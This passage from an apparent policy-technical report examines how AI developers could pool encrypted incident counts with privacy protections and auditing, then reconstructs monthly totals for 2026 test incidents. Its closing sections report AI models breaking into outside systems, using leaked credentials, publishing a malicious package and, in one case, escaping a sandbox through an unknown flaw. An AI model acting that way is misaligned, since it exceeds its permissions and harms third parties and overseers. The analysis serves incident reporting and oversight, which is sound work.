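The definition has to count only descriptions that would rarely isolate a firm by chance. A description that fits a fifth of all firms will fit exactly one of five randomly chosen firms about 41% of the time, so isolating a firm with it doesn't show that the total gave anything away.

Cohen and Nissim showed that *k-anonymity*, a common technique that makes each record look the same as at least k − 1 others, does not prevent singling out, and that two results can be unsafe together even if each is safe alone. However, the definition treats the records as random draws from a larger population. This is reasonable for SCRAM's firms, whose names are secret, but it fits AI developers less well because everybody would probably know which five were taking part and would want to know their counts.

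*Differential privacy* is more useful here. It limits how much any one contributor's data can change the probability of a published result. *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, an earlier version of the paper by Clark and colleagues, gives the formal condition, which is essentially:

P(M(d₁) ∈ S) / P(M(d₂) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε

Here d₁ and d₂ are two versions of the data that differ in one developer's record, M is the method that produces the published figure, and S is any set of possible figures. The privacy limit is ε (epsilon). At ε = 0 the published figure does not depend on the data, and as ε grows the figure can reveal more.

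At ε = 1, the ratio can be at most about 2.7. If a rival knows everything about the other developers and thinks there is an even chance that C had a break-in, it can be at most 73% sure of the break-in after seeing the published figure. At ε = 10, the limit is 99.995%.

Magrefty concluded that existing privacy methods were inadequate for small datasets. An earlier MIT thesis, Pence's *Beyond Cryptography* (2022), looked for an alternative to differential privacy for SCRAM's counts, because the platform had few contributors and could tolerate little noise. Pence's alternative, *deniable privacy*, was meant to keep the counts accurate enough to use. The case for special methods is even stronger with five developers.

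### Rules from official statistics

The simplest defence is to publish a total only if enough companies contributed. Statistical offices normally require at least three, because with two, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. Linehan and Dineen illustrate this in *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, written for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, with two imaginary uranium miners that don't know about each other. If the office publishes the industry's revenue of €100 million, the company that earned €95 million learns that another earned €5 million. Linehan and Dineen also note that people often cite a minimum of five for business statistics.

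Five developers would meet that minimum only if all of them took part and the rule counted zeros as contributions. SACTI's rule counts only figures above zero, so the example above would have three contributors. SACTI also reveals how many figures were above zero. B, which had no break-ins, would learn from that count that three of the other four developers had them. *Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs* compares SACTI's form of privacy to k-anonymity, which Cohen and Nissim found inadequate.

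Statistical offices also use *dominance rules*, which catch totals that belong mostly to one or two companies. Under an (n, k) rule, the office withholds a total if the n largest contributions make up more than k% of it. The *p% rule* instead considers how closely the second-largest contributor could estimate the largest contribution. If X is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the office withholds the total when

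X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁

The rules can give different results for the same total. C and A had 11 of the 13 break-ins, or 85%, so a (2, 80) rule would withhold the figure. The corresponding p% rule, with p at 25, would allow it, because subtracting C's seven and A's four from the total leaves two, which is more than 25% of seven. A could subtract its own count and conclude that C had at most nine, which is 29% more than C's actual count. *Magnitude tabular data* recommends the p% rule because the (2, k) rule tends to withhold more than necessary.

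These rules suit a statistical office, which sees every company's figure and keeps the settings of its dominance rules secret. A group of developers has neither advantage. The members would have to agree on k or p themselves, so the companies best placed to exploit the settings would know them. Checking for dominance also means finding the largest counts while they are still encrypted, which takes more than addition. (Competition law sets its own limits on publishing pooled data.)

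Withholding a total also reveals information. If the group used a known (2, 80) rule and withheld the total for break-ins one quarter, readers would learn that two developers accounted for most of them. Clark and colleagues explain that this is why differential privacy requires choosing the amount of noise before anyone looks at the data.

The missing figure may also be easy to recover. If the group still published 33 incidents overall and 20 near-misses, with break-ins as the only other category, anyone could work out that there had been 13 break-ins. To prevent this, the group would have to withhold one of the other figures too, which statisticians call *secondary suppression*. With only six categories, withholding figures this way might soon leave little to publish.

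### Laplace noise

The group could instead publish every total and make it deliberately inexact. A standard method is to add a random number from the *Laplace distribution*, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The size of the noise depends on ε and on the *sensitivity*, which is the most that one developer could change the result:

b = sensitivity / ε

The standard deviation, a measure of the typical error, is b times the square root of 2.

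Incident counts have no natural maximum, so the developers would first have to agree on a cap. With a cap of 10, a developer that had 15 break-ins would report 10. One developer could then change the total by at most 10, so at ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14, which is larger than the total of 13. In 95% of cases the published figure would be within 30 of the true one, so a total of 13 could easily be published as −10 or 35.

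Asking a yes-or-no question greatly reduces the noise. If each developer reports only whether it had at least one break-in, the sensitivity falls to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.4. In the example, three developers would answer yes. After rounding, the published figure would be exactly right 39% of the time and within one of the true count 78% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a problem that nearly every developer has from one that almost none has, but not to detect that one more developer has the problem this quarter than last.

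Clark and colleagues recommend this kind of change. In their patching example, they replace the average with the share of firms that have patched more than half their computers. If the share is zero, the firms are still embarrassed, but any one of them can say it had patched 49%.

They also show that the published average is less accurate when there are fewer firms. With 100 firms and ε = 1, it is within 3 percentage points of the true average 95% of the time. With 10 firms, the margin grows to 30 points. By the same calculation, it would be 60 points with five firms, so a true average of 50% could be published as less than zero or more than 100%.

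Raising ε to 10 would make the figure for 10 firms as accurate as the one for 100, but an attacker who knew nine of the answers could then make a very good guess at the tenth. Clark and colleagues argue that with small samples, analysts should consider what a realistic attacker knows instead of assuming the worst. In their example of 100 firms, an attacker missing just two values would learn essentially nothing from the noisy average. This is less reassuring for a group of five AI developers, where the worst-case attacker needs to know only four counts, some of which may already be public.

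The noise added for differential privacy doesn't prevent harm that a total does to the whole group, and it wasn't designed to. If the total suggests that nearly every developer had a break-in, a developer that had none will suffer by association, even if it never took part in the aggregation. Companies may also fear that regulators will use the totals as evidence for new rules.

Clark and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the harm that a disclosure could do, choosing the noise to match, and only then calculating ε. Five developers might, for example, publish exact totals for near-misses that affected nobody outside the company, but only a noisy yes-or-no figure for break-ins. Rivals could still make all the deductions described above about the near-misses, so the developers would have to decide that this was acceptable. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*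 (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) also offers guidance on judging such privacy guarantees.

### Magrefty's remedies with five developers

Magrefty proposed two techniques for small datasets. One, *integer-binary randomised response*, turns each whole number into yes-or-no questions, then randomises the answers to make them deniable. Suppose each developer is asked whether it had a break-in, and answers truthfully with probability 0.75 and falsely otherwise. A developer that had a break-in is then three times as likely to say yes as one that didn't, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

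Readers have to correct for the false answers. If k of the five developers had a break-in, the expected number of yeses is

0.75k + 0.25(5 − k) = 1.25 + 0.5k

To estimate k, a reader subtracts 1.25 from the number of yeses and doubles the result. The estimate's standard deviation is about 1.9. When the true number is three, as in the example, the most likely outcome is three yeses and an estimate of 3.5. But 38% of the time there are two or fewer yeses, which give an estimate of 1.5 or lower. Some estimates are impossible, such as the 7.5 that results when all five developers report yes.

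Asking only one question also discards most of the information in a count. To recover some of it, the group could ask whether each developer had at least one break-in, at least three, and at least six. But if a developer's count went from zero to seven, all three answers would change, so together the answers could shift an attacker's odds by a factor of 27 instead of 3. Keeping the factor at 3 would require developers to answer each question truthfully only 59% of the time. The standard deviation for each question would then be about 6, on a scale from 0 to 5.

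Magrefty's other technique, *clustering-based output perturbation*, groups similar values and reports summary statistics for each group, to hide individual figures while preserving the general shape of the data. In the example, the natural clusters are (0, 0, 2) and (4, 7). If the developers published exact averages, readers would see that three developers averaged 0.7 break-ins and two averaged 5.5. A would recognise that it was in the upper pair, double 5.5, subtract its own four, and get C's seven.

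A cluster needs at least three members to stop one member from working out another's count, and five developers can't form two clusters of three. The developers could publish something vaguer, for example that most of them had few break-ins and some had several. That would be safer but would make trends hard to see.

Magrefty judged that both techniques balance privacy and usefulness. But SCRAM's rounds had between seven and 84 participants, and the techniques have less data to use with only five.

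### Adding the noise before decryption

If the developers added noise only after decrypting the exact total, they would all have seen the number they were trying to hide. The noise they already add to their decryption shares doesn't hide the total, because rounding removes it.

Each developer therefore has to add the privacy noise, a random whole number, to its count before encrypting it, so that nobody ever sees the total without the noise. *Benchmarking Secure Sampling Protocols for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes how several parties can each contribute part of the noise so that the parts add up to the right distribution. With five developers, each would supply a fifth of the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

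Colluding developers can undo some of this by subtracting their own contributions from the total. If half the parties might collude, each must add twice as much noise. If a developer wants protection even when the other four collude, its own noise must be enough by itself. If all five add that much noise, the standard deviation of the yes-or-no figure rises from 1.4 to 3.2, and that of the capped count from 14 to 32.

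Randomised response already protects each developer against the other four, because each answer is deniable on its own. Its standard deviation is only 1.9, at almost the same ε. This makes it a better choice than Laplace noise for five companies that don't trust one another.

### Monthly totals

Each new release uses up more of the privacy limit. In the simplest form of accounting, the values of ε add up, so 12 monthly figures at ε = 1 bring the year's total to 12. A total of 12 could shift an attacker's odds by a factor of more than 160,000. To keep the whole year at ε = 1, the group would have to release each monthly figure at ε = 1/12. In a group of five, even a yes-or-no figure would then have a standard deviation of 17.

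The group could make a weaker promise to protect what each developer reports in any one month, but not its record for the year. It could then use ε = 1 every month. This gets harder if the group publishes running totals, because a break-in in January affects every later total.

A well-known method for running totals is the *binary tree mechanism*, which *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2026) describes. It adds noise to sums for blocks of time, then combines the blocks. Eight months of data would have a block for each month, each pair of months, each half and the whole period. The running total for seven months adds the blocks for months 1 to 4, months 5 and 6, and month 7, so it contains three pieces of noise instead of seven.

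However, each month belongs to four blocks, so each block needs four times as much noise. For yes-or-no answers at ε = 1, the seven-month total would have a standard deviation of 9.8, compared with 3.7 from adding seven noisy monthly figures. The tree is worth using only for series much longer than a few developers would publish.

Better mathematics won't remove the problem, so a small group does better to publish less often. *Improved Error Bounds for Pure Differentially Private Continual Counting via Matrix Factorization* (2026) presents a method that reduces the tree's error by a factor of 25. But Harrison and Leeman (2026) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Continual Counting* that no method can improve on the tree by more than a constant factor as the number of releases grows, even if it has the whole series in advance.

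### More contributors or longer periods

The noise in a total depends on how much one developer could change the total, not on how many take part. A larger group can therefore publish a more useful figure with the same protection. The table compares five developers with 50, assuming the same average number of incidents per developer.

| What the group publishes | ε | Standard deviation, 5 contributors | Standard deviation, 50 contributors |
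|---|---|---|---|
| Count capped at 10 each, Laplace noise | 1 | 14, on a total of 13 | 14, on a total of 130 |
| Yes-or-no answers, Laplace noise | 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers, enough Laplace noise from each contributor to withstand collusion by all the others | 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Yes-or-no answers, randomised response | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.1 |

With randomised response, the noise in the total grows more slowly than the size of the group. If only the sum is visible, a larger group also gives each member more privacy, because the other answers help mask theirs. *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022) calls this *privacy amplification by aggregation*. In a group of 50, a member would lose this benefit completely only if an attacker knew the other 49 answers.

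Adding smaller developers might not hide much, though. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which earns 99% of the revenue. The total is a close estimate of that company's revenue, however many small companies the statisticians include. If 45 small AI developers joined the original five and had two break-ins between them, the total would rise only from 13 to 15. Laplace noise would still overwhelm the total, and without noise the total would reveal nearly as much about C as before.

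Deployers, the companies that build products on other companies' models, might have more incidents to report. But if only the developer whose model acted counts an event, those incidents are already in the developers' counts. Deployers would need a separate count, which would measure something different.

Releasing totals yearly instead of quarterly helps with yes-or-no answers but not with capped counts, because the cap has to rise along with the counts. With an annual cap of 40 and a total of 52, the noise has a standard deviation of 57. For yes-or-no answers, the standard deviation is 1.4 for one annual release at ε = 1, compared with 5.7 for each of four quarterly releases that share the same limit. But over a whole year all five developers might well answer yes, and a figure close to five would reveal roughly what each had said. The group could ask a question that fewer developers would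 answer yes to, such as whether they had more than five break-ins, but readers might still wait a year to learn about a problem that began in January.

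## False, careless and missing contributions

A developer can hide incidents by encrypting a smaller number. In the example of the five developers with 4, 0, 7, 2 and 0 break-ins, if C enters 0 instead of 7, the published total is 6 instead of 13, and the others cannot tell. A, with four break-ins, would conclude that it had two thirds of the group's total, when its true share was less than a third. C can still work out the true total by adding its seven back.

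Lying is only one of the ways in which a count can be wrong:

| Failure | Example | What cryptography can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or format error | C types 70, or 1, instead of 7 | Reject the 70, if the group has agreed a cap of 10 | Recognise that the 1 is wrong |
| Deliberate understatement | C enters 0 | Almost nothing | Tell a false zero from a true one |
| Inflated or absurd value | C enters 60,000 | Reject anything above the cap | Stop C from entering 10 |
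| Undetected incident | C's monitoring missed all seven, so C enters 0 in good faith | Nothing | Find the incidents |

Cryptography can catch a few more typing errors if each developer also enters its total number of incidents. The others can then check, without seeing any of the numbers, that the counts in its categories add up to that total. A single mistyped figure will fail the check, but a lying developer will make its figures consistent.

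### Proving that a count lies between 0 and 10

Without input checks, one participant can ruin a total. Bottazzi's *Greco* gives the example of an encrypted election in which valid votes are 0 and 1, and somebody encrypts 145,127,835. People would at least notice that the result was absurd. A number that wraps round can do more harm because the total may still look plausible. With t at 65,537, C could enter 65,534, which acts as −3. The other developers have six break-ins between them, so the published total would be 3, hiding three of their break-ins and all seven of C's.

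A *range proof* prevents this by showing that a hidden number lies between 0 and an agreed cap, without revealing anything else about it. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification from an internet research body, includes a simple range proof for secret-shared counts.

Suppose the cap is 10. The developer writes its count as four digits, each 0 or 1, worth 1, 2, 4 and 3. A count of 7 is 1110, because 1 + 2 + 4 = 7. In ordinary binary the last digit would be worth 8, and the developer could write anything up to 15. With a last digit worth 3, the four digits add up to at most 10, so any combination of digits is a permitted count.

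As in SACTI, the developer then has to prove that every digit b is 0 or 1 by showing that b² − b = 0. If it tried to enter 12 by putting a 3 in the position worth 4, the proof would fail because 3² − 3 is 6.

The developer secret-shares the digits among two or more servers. These can add digits using only their own pieces, but they can't square them that way. So the developer does the squaring, and the servers check its work:

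1. The developer finds a polynomial f whose values at four agreed points are its digits. At a fifth point, the value is a random number.
2. It calculates h = f² − f, which is zero at the four agreed points if every digit is 0 or 1. It splits h into pieces and sends them to the servers too.
3. The servers check that h is zero at those four points, by revealing only a randomly weighted sum of the four values.
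4. They choose another point r that the developer couldn't predict, combine their pieces to reveal f(r) and h(r), and check that h(r) = f(r)² − f(r). The random number from step 1 stops f(r) from revealing the digits.

A developer with a 3 among its digits fails step 3 if it calculates h honestly. If it sends a false h that is zero in the right places, it will almost certainly fail step 4, because the false polynomial can match the true one at 14 points at most. The servers choose r from about 2⁶⁴ values, so the false h has less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of passing.

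With this check, a dishonest developer can move the total by at most 10, but some honest entries are also rejected. A correction of −5 is outside the range, so the group would need a separate position for corrections, where developers add 10 to each correction and prove that the result is between 0 and 20. Laplace noise causes the same problem, since it can turn a count of 4 into −9. If outside servers add up the counts, they can also add the noise after checking them. Randomised response avoids the problem because its answers are always 0 or 1.

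### Who checks, and what it costs

*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) introduced this way of letting servers check secret-shared inputs. It was meant for services that collect data from millions of phones or cars, where a car shouldn't be able to report a speed of 100,000 km/h. With five servers around the world, Prio was 5.7 times slower than collecting the same data with no privacy, while a comparison system that used conventional proofs was 267 times slower. For a survey of 434 true-or-false questions, each participant's device needed 26 milliseconds of computation, and the servers needed less than 2 milliseconds per submission. An AI developer with 18 categories and a cap of 10 would have only 72 digits to prove, four times a year.

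The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, is standardising a system that can use Prio's checks. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026), still a draft in October, specifies exactly two servers. Together they check each submission and discard it if it is invalid. They also store the random identifier of every submission to avoid counting any twice, and refuse submissions for a period whose total they have already released.

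The protocol is meant for large crowds, in which one person might pose as hundreds. Geoghegan and colleagues describe a survey of heights that accepts only values from 80 to 250 cm. Someone who submits many false heights of 250 cm can still distort the average. With five known companies, this is easy to prevent, because each can sign its submission and the servers can accept one per company per quarter.

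The servers are a bigger concern. The counts stay private if either server is honest, but the total is reliable only if both are, because a dishonest server can change it by any amount. It would also be unwise to let the developers act as the servers, although that is the simplest way to add up secret-shared counts. A developer would then help check its own submission, and one that knows the servers' secret key for choosing r can forge a proof.

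Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem because a developer can attach a proof to its ciphertext that anyone can check, so each of the five could verify the other four. Bottazzi measured 685 milliseconds to produce such a proof on a laptop and about 3 milliseconds to check it. That was for a ciphertext with 1,024 coefficients and a 27-bit q, whereas the settings described earlier use 8,192 coefficients and a 218-bit q. If the time grows in proportion to the amount of data, a proof would take a minute or so. The proof would show only that the developer had encrypted something correctly, so the developer would also have to prove that the value was within the allowed range.

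Newer systems combine the two proofs. In *TAPAS* (2026), the participant sends one server its ciphertext and a proof that the encryption is correct and the input is within bounds. It sends a second server the information needed to remove the mask. *Armadillo* (2025) needs only one server. Shorter proofs usually take longer to make, and Bernard, Elkazdadi and colleagues (2026) accept slightly longer proofs to reduce the computation. Five companies sending one file a quarter could tolerate either longer proofs or more computation, but they would find it harder to hire people who can tell whether the proof software is correct.

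The developers' keys need proofs too. The multiparty encryption protocol of Mouchet, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues (2021), in *Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption from Ring-Learning-with-Errors*, assumes that participants are semi-honest. A participant that breaks the rules can spoil a total, and may also be able to work out the secret key if the group decrypts a deliberately malformed ciphertext and shares the result. The proofs in *PELTA* (2023) were the first practical defence. Hwang, Lee and colleagues, in *Practical Zero-Knowledge PIOP for Public Key and Ciphertext Generation*, made the proofs for encryption keys 70 times faster to produce. They put the time for all the proofs needed to set up a joint key at 13 minutes, which is acceptable for something a group does once.

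### Why a valid count can still be false

All these methods protect best against inflated numbers. This suits Prio, because an app's developer might well want to exaggerate the app's popularity. AI developers instead have an incentive to report too few incidents, and a false report of zero always falls within the allowed range.

A range proof can't detect a false count that falls within the allowed range, and neither can a cleverer proof, because the calculation uses numbers that the developer supplied. If C had seven break-ins but reports none, it encrypts 0 and proves that 0 is between 0 and 10, exactly as it would if it had had none. The test has the same input in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. *Secure aggregation of sufficiently many private inputs* acknowledges that an erroneous input "cannot be prevented in any protocol".

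Even a protocol with *malicious security*, the stronger standard that cryptographers use when participants may break the rules, lets each participant choose its own input, though it forces the participant to process that input correctly.

Fear of damaging its reputation may deter a large AI company from lying in a public report, but this deterrent is weaker when reports are encrypted. If C published a count of zero under its own name, a former employee or a company that C's model had broken into could contradict it. With encryption, nobody outside C knows that it entered zero, so a whistleblower who knows about the seven break-ins has no public statement to compare them with. Even if somebody proved that the total was too low, any of the five companies could be responsible.

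Randomised response makes lying even harder to detect. If each developer must answer falsely a quarter of the time, a developer that always says no can attribute its false answers to chance. An auditor would have to check the random draws as well as the answers.

Reputation can deter lying only if someone has a realistic chance of tracing a false count to the company that sent it. That requires tying the count to evidence.

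### Committing to the log

A developer can publish a *commitment* to its incident log, which fixes the contents without revealing them. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

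For a log of 200 entries, the developer adds a secret random number to each entry so that nobody can check a guess about its contents. It takes the fingerprint of each entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs, takes the fingerprint of each pair, and continues until only one is left, which it publishes. To show later that an entry was in the log, it reveals the entry, its random number, and about eight of the intermediate fingerprints.

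The developer should publish a fingerprint of its log every day or every week. If it publishes one only once a quarter, it has three months to rewrite the log. With daily fingerprints, it has to decide whether to hide a break-in before it knows whether the victim has noticed.

But a commitment to the incident log can't reveal an incident that nobody entered. The developer needs to commit to something earlier in the process, such as automatically recorded alerts from its monitoring system. Committing to the transcripts of what the models did would be better still. The developer must also keep the transcripts until somebody wants to read them, since a fingerprint can't restore a deleted file. GovAI recommends that the rules specify which data developers must preserve.

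An auditor also has to check that the count the developer shows is the one it encrypted. The developer gives the auditor the count and the random numbers it used for encryption, and the auditor repeats the calculation. In the toy example, A would show its count of 4 and the numbers 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor would get A's published ciphertext, (9534, 1234). If A claimed a count of 3, it would need an error of 501 to get the same ciphertext, but errors are supposed to be tiny.

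Auditing requires some of the trust in third parties that encryption was meant to remove, because the auditor sees the developer's true count. Each developer could use a different auditor, so that no single firm sees all five counts. A court might still be able to demand an auditor's notes, even if the auditor has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### The chance of finding an omission

Suppose C's monitoring system produced 200 alerts in a quarter, and seven were real break-ins. C labelled four of those seven as false alarms and entered a count of 3. After C commits to the alerts, the auditor picks 40 at random and reads them in full.

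The chance that the sample contains none of the four mislabelled alerts is

(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × (157/197) ≈ 0.41

So the auditor has a 59% chance of drawing at least one. Suppose it draws alert 112, which C closed as a false alarm, and the transcript shows an agent logging in to another company's server. The auditor now knows that C's count was too low, but not by how much, so it should read the other 160 alerts.

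| Alerts read, out of 200 | Chance of drawing an omission if there is one | If there are four |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 35% |
| 40 | 20% | 59% |
| 100 | 50% | 94% |

If C hides four break-ins every quarter and the auditor reads 40 alerts each time, the chance of catching C within a year is 97%. A single omission is much harder to find. The figures also depend on the auditor recognising every break-in it reads about. If it recognises only four in five, the chance of catching C in a single quarter falls from 59% to about 50%.

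The auditor could improve these odds by reading every alert in which an agent connected to an outside system and sampling the rest. The auditor also needs to choose the sample after the commitment, using a random source that C can't influence. Otherwise C can make sure the sampled alerts are clean.

Random sampling works much less well on raw transcripts. If the three incidents in Anthropic's 141,006 test runs took up one run each, an auditor who read 1,000 random runs would have about a 2% chance of finding any of them, and would need to read about 89,000 for a 95% chance. The auditor would do better to run its own monitoring model over all the transcripts, inside the company, and read the ones it flags. This would also find some break-ins that C's monitoring had missed, which sampling C's alerts can't do.

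### Comparing counts with events that become public

Incidents that become public can be used to check the totals. Suppose C entered 0, making the published total 6, and A and D have announced their four and two break-ins. A company then reveals that C's model broke into its systems during the same quarter. There are now seven known break-ins but a published total of six, so at least one developer's count was wrong. This check works only when most incidents become public. If the total had been 13, the seventh known break-in would not have revealed an error.

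C might reply that it hadn't known about the break-in, and this could well be true. Anthropic found its January incident only in September, so an honest count for the first quarter would have left it out. An auditor can help settle the question by checking C's committed log, without publishing it. If the log shows that an employee read and closed an alert from that quarter, C should explain why it didn't count the break-in. If the log contains no alert, C's monitoring failed, and the group should correct the total.

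Public disclosures can also set a minimum for a developer's count. If A has announced four break-ins, the group can require it to prove that its count lies between 4 and 10. A subtracts 4 from its hidden count and proves that the result is between 0 and 6. This reveals nothing new about A, and it stops A from leaving incidents it has already admitted out of the total. This is the only case where a range proof prevents understatement, and it doesn't cover incidents that are still secret.

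### Taking the total and contributing nothing

Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues hoped encryption would reduce free-riding, but it also makes free-riding harder to detect. On an ordinary sharing platform, members can see who never posts. In an encrypted count, they can't tell a developer that sends zeros every quarter from one that spends months searching its transcripts.

The free rider also gets the full benefit. C learns the other four members' combined total whether it enters 0 or 7, so only the honest members get a less accurate figure.

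Companies outside the group can also free-ride by reading a published total. The group could prevent this by re-encrypting the total for its members only, but then the public couldn't read it either.

SACTI's requirement for a minimum number of positive counts doesn't solve the problem, because the group would treat a developer with no incidents as if it had contributed nothing. It makes more sense to require evidence that each developer looked for incidents. Before each release, every member's auditor could confirm how many transcripts the developer searched and how many planted incidents its monitoring found. These figures are easier to audit than a claim that nothing happened. A developer could still falsify them, but it would have to invent a search of thousands of transcripts instead of entering a zero.

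The group could then re-encrypt the total only for members that passed. However, a member that failed would still hold a share of the key and could block decryption by refusing to help, unless the group had accepted the weaker privacy of a key that any four of the five members can use.

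## What totals would have shown about the 2026 incidents

The developers have published enough dates about the 2026 break-ins to work out roughly what each knew in a given month. The table lists the incidents in which a model entered an outside organisation's systems without permission during a test, using the companies' own method of counting.

| Developer and incident | Number | When it happened | When the developer found out | When the developer disclosed it |
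|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | January | August | 9 September |
| Anthropic, three other models | 3 | April or later | 24 July | 30 July |
| Google, Gemini | 3 | May | Probably late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | 1 | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | 1 | Not published | 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | 1 | Not published | Probably late July | 5 August |

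The "late July" entries come from a spokesperson for Irregular, who says the company notified the relevant developers then (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Google and Meta may have noticed something earlier.

### A reconstruction of the monthly totals

Nobody collected encrypted totals in 2026. The figures below are a reconstruction, and they depend on these assumptions:

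- Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had been sending in encrypted counts since January, and published each month's exact total on the 10th of the next month.
- Each developer counted an incident in the month it found out about it.
- Google and Meta found out in late July.
- All four counted honestly.
- Taking part didn't make anyone search sooner than they actually did.

| Month | Published on | Total | Incidents now known to have happened that month |
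|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 February | 0 | 1 |
| February | 10 March | 0 | None dated |
| March | 10 April | 0 | None dated |
| April | 10 May | 0 | At least 1 |
| May | 10 June | 0 | At least 3 |
| June | 10 July | 0 | None dated |
| July | 10 August | 9 | At least 1 |
| August | 10 September | 1 | None dated |

(Four of the ten incidents have no published month, so the last column adds up to only six.)

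The total would have been zero for the first six months, although at least five incidents had happened by the end of May. A developer reading those zeros would have had less reason to check its own tests.

The public would have learned something new only from the July total. By 10 August the four companies had announced six incidents, so a total of nine would have meant that three were still undisclosed. Google was the only company that hadn't announced any, so most readers would have guessed that the three were Google's, 39 days before it confirmed them. That would have been the most newsworthy thing about the total, although the encryption was supposed to hide which company had reported the incidents. Readers couldn't have been certain, because another company's disclosure might have been incomplete, as Anthropic's was.

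The noise described earlier would have prevented this, but it would also have made the total useless. With a cap of 10 incidents per developer and ε = 1, nobody could have told a total of nine from a total of zero. Yes-or-no answers would not have helped, because all four developers would have said yes for July, and an exact figure of four out of four would have exposed Google just as clearly.

The August total would have come out a day after Anthropic disclosed its January incident. If the group had published quarterly, its first total above zero would have come out on 10 October, after every incident in the table was public.

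The July result depends heavily on when Google counted its incidents. If Google had waited until it finished investigating, the July total would have been six, matching what the companies had already announced. If it had noticed the incidents in May, the total published on 10 June would have been three, giving a valuable warning roughly six weeks before any developer went public.

The early signs that an OpenAI team noticed in late May could also have led to a warning. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, agents used other people's leaked credentials on 26 May to set up a small program on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had counted this, the May total would have been at least one. Anthropic might then have searched its transcripts in June instead of July, when it took only a day to find three incidents. But the episode happened during a research workload that may not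 have counted as a test, and a company is unlikely to include an observation in its count vector if its own incident team never hears about it.

A count of milder incidents might have risen earlier. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents that were using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Under the six-category list proposed earlier, this would count as an incident in which an agent broke its operator's limits but affected no outsider. The June total for that category would have been published on 10 July, a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. However, the category probably contains many incidents, so one more would have been easy to overlook.

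### Ten incidents, or 29

The total also depends on what the developers agree to count. Each row below changes one rule and leaves the others alone.

| Change to the counting rule | Total for January to August |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Count each of Anthropic's test runs separately | 13 |
| Add four accounts on other services that OpenAI's agents used during the Hugging Face breach | 14 |
| Count each of the 15 outside systems that ran a malicious package Claude had published | 24 |
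| Add the 19 events from the UK AI Security Institute's exercise | 29 |

The Institute's 19 events are especially hard to classify. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the Institute gave Claude internet access deliberately, whereas Irregular did so by mistake. The developers could reasonably leave the events out of a count of containment failures but include them in a count of unauthorised actions.

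A loosely worded category, such as "a model reached a live outside system during a test", would also cover the visa applications and the false police tip. It might include a case mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), in which a pre-release OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment) and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code.

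A total from four American companies would leave out incidents from other developers, whatever rule the companies used. For example, a bulletin by CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, lists a similar episode involving Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

### Questions a total can and can't answer

People who look at incident data usually want to know some of the following:

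| Question | Can a total answer it? |
|---|---|
| How common is this? | Yes, if developers also report how many tests they ran |
| Is it rising or falling? | Only if developers search equally hard each month |
| Is my company unusual? | Yes, roughly |
| What caused it? | No |
| Which safeguard failed? | Only if the developers listed that safeguard in advance |
| What should we fix? | No |

The reconstructed series is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 9, 1. Developers found most of the incidents in July, which makes the series look like a sudden outbreak that month that was nearly over by August. The group could reduce this problem by assigning incidents to the month they happened and revising the old totals. In August it would have changed May's total from 0 to at least 3, and in September it would have changed January's from 0 to 1. These revisions would make the history more accurate, but they would come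 too late to serve as early warnings.

Detection delays would be worth adding to the vector. Hoefer points out that an incident has several dates, and for the false police tip they were about two months apart. If each developer entered the sum of its delays in days, the group could divide the total by the number of incidents to get an average. If that average were long, readers would know that a recent count of zero might only mean that incidents had not been detected yet.

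Totals are most useful for showing a developer how it compares with the others. Meta, with one incident, would have seen that the average was just over two. Google and Anthropic would each have seen that it had a third of the July total. But a company that learns its failures are typical may feel less urgency about fixing them.

Totals are worst at showing causes. Of the nine incidents in the July total, eight happened in Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes them to internet access that was unintentionally available. The spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and told Sabin that Google's case involved the same security issues. A fictional target also had the same name as a real company or website in one of Anthropic's incidents, in Google's, and in the OpenAI test described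 by Willison (2026).

In eight of the nine cases, the network was open. Agents broke out of a secure environment only in the Hugging Face breach, where they exploited a previously unknown flaw. A reader who saw only the total could not tell these cases apart and might conclude that models had learned to break out of secure environments. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the year's testing failures came from faulty test environments, which years-old security standards would have prevented. That seems right for the Irregular cases but less convincing for the Hugging Face breach.

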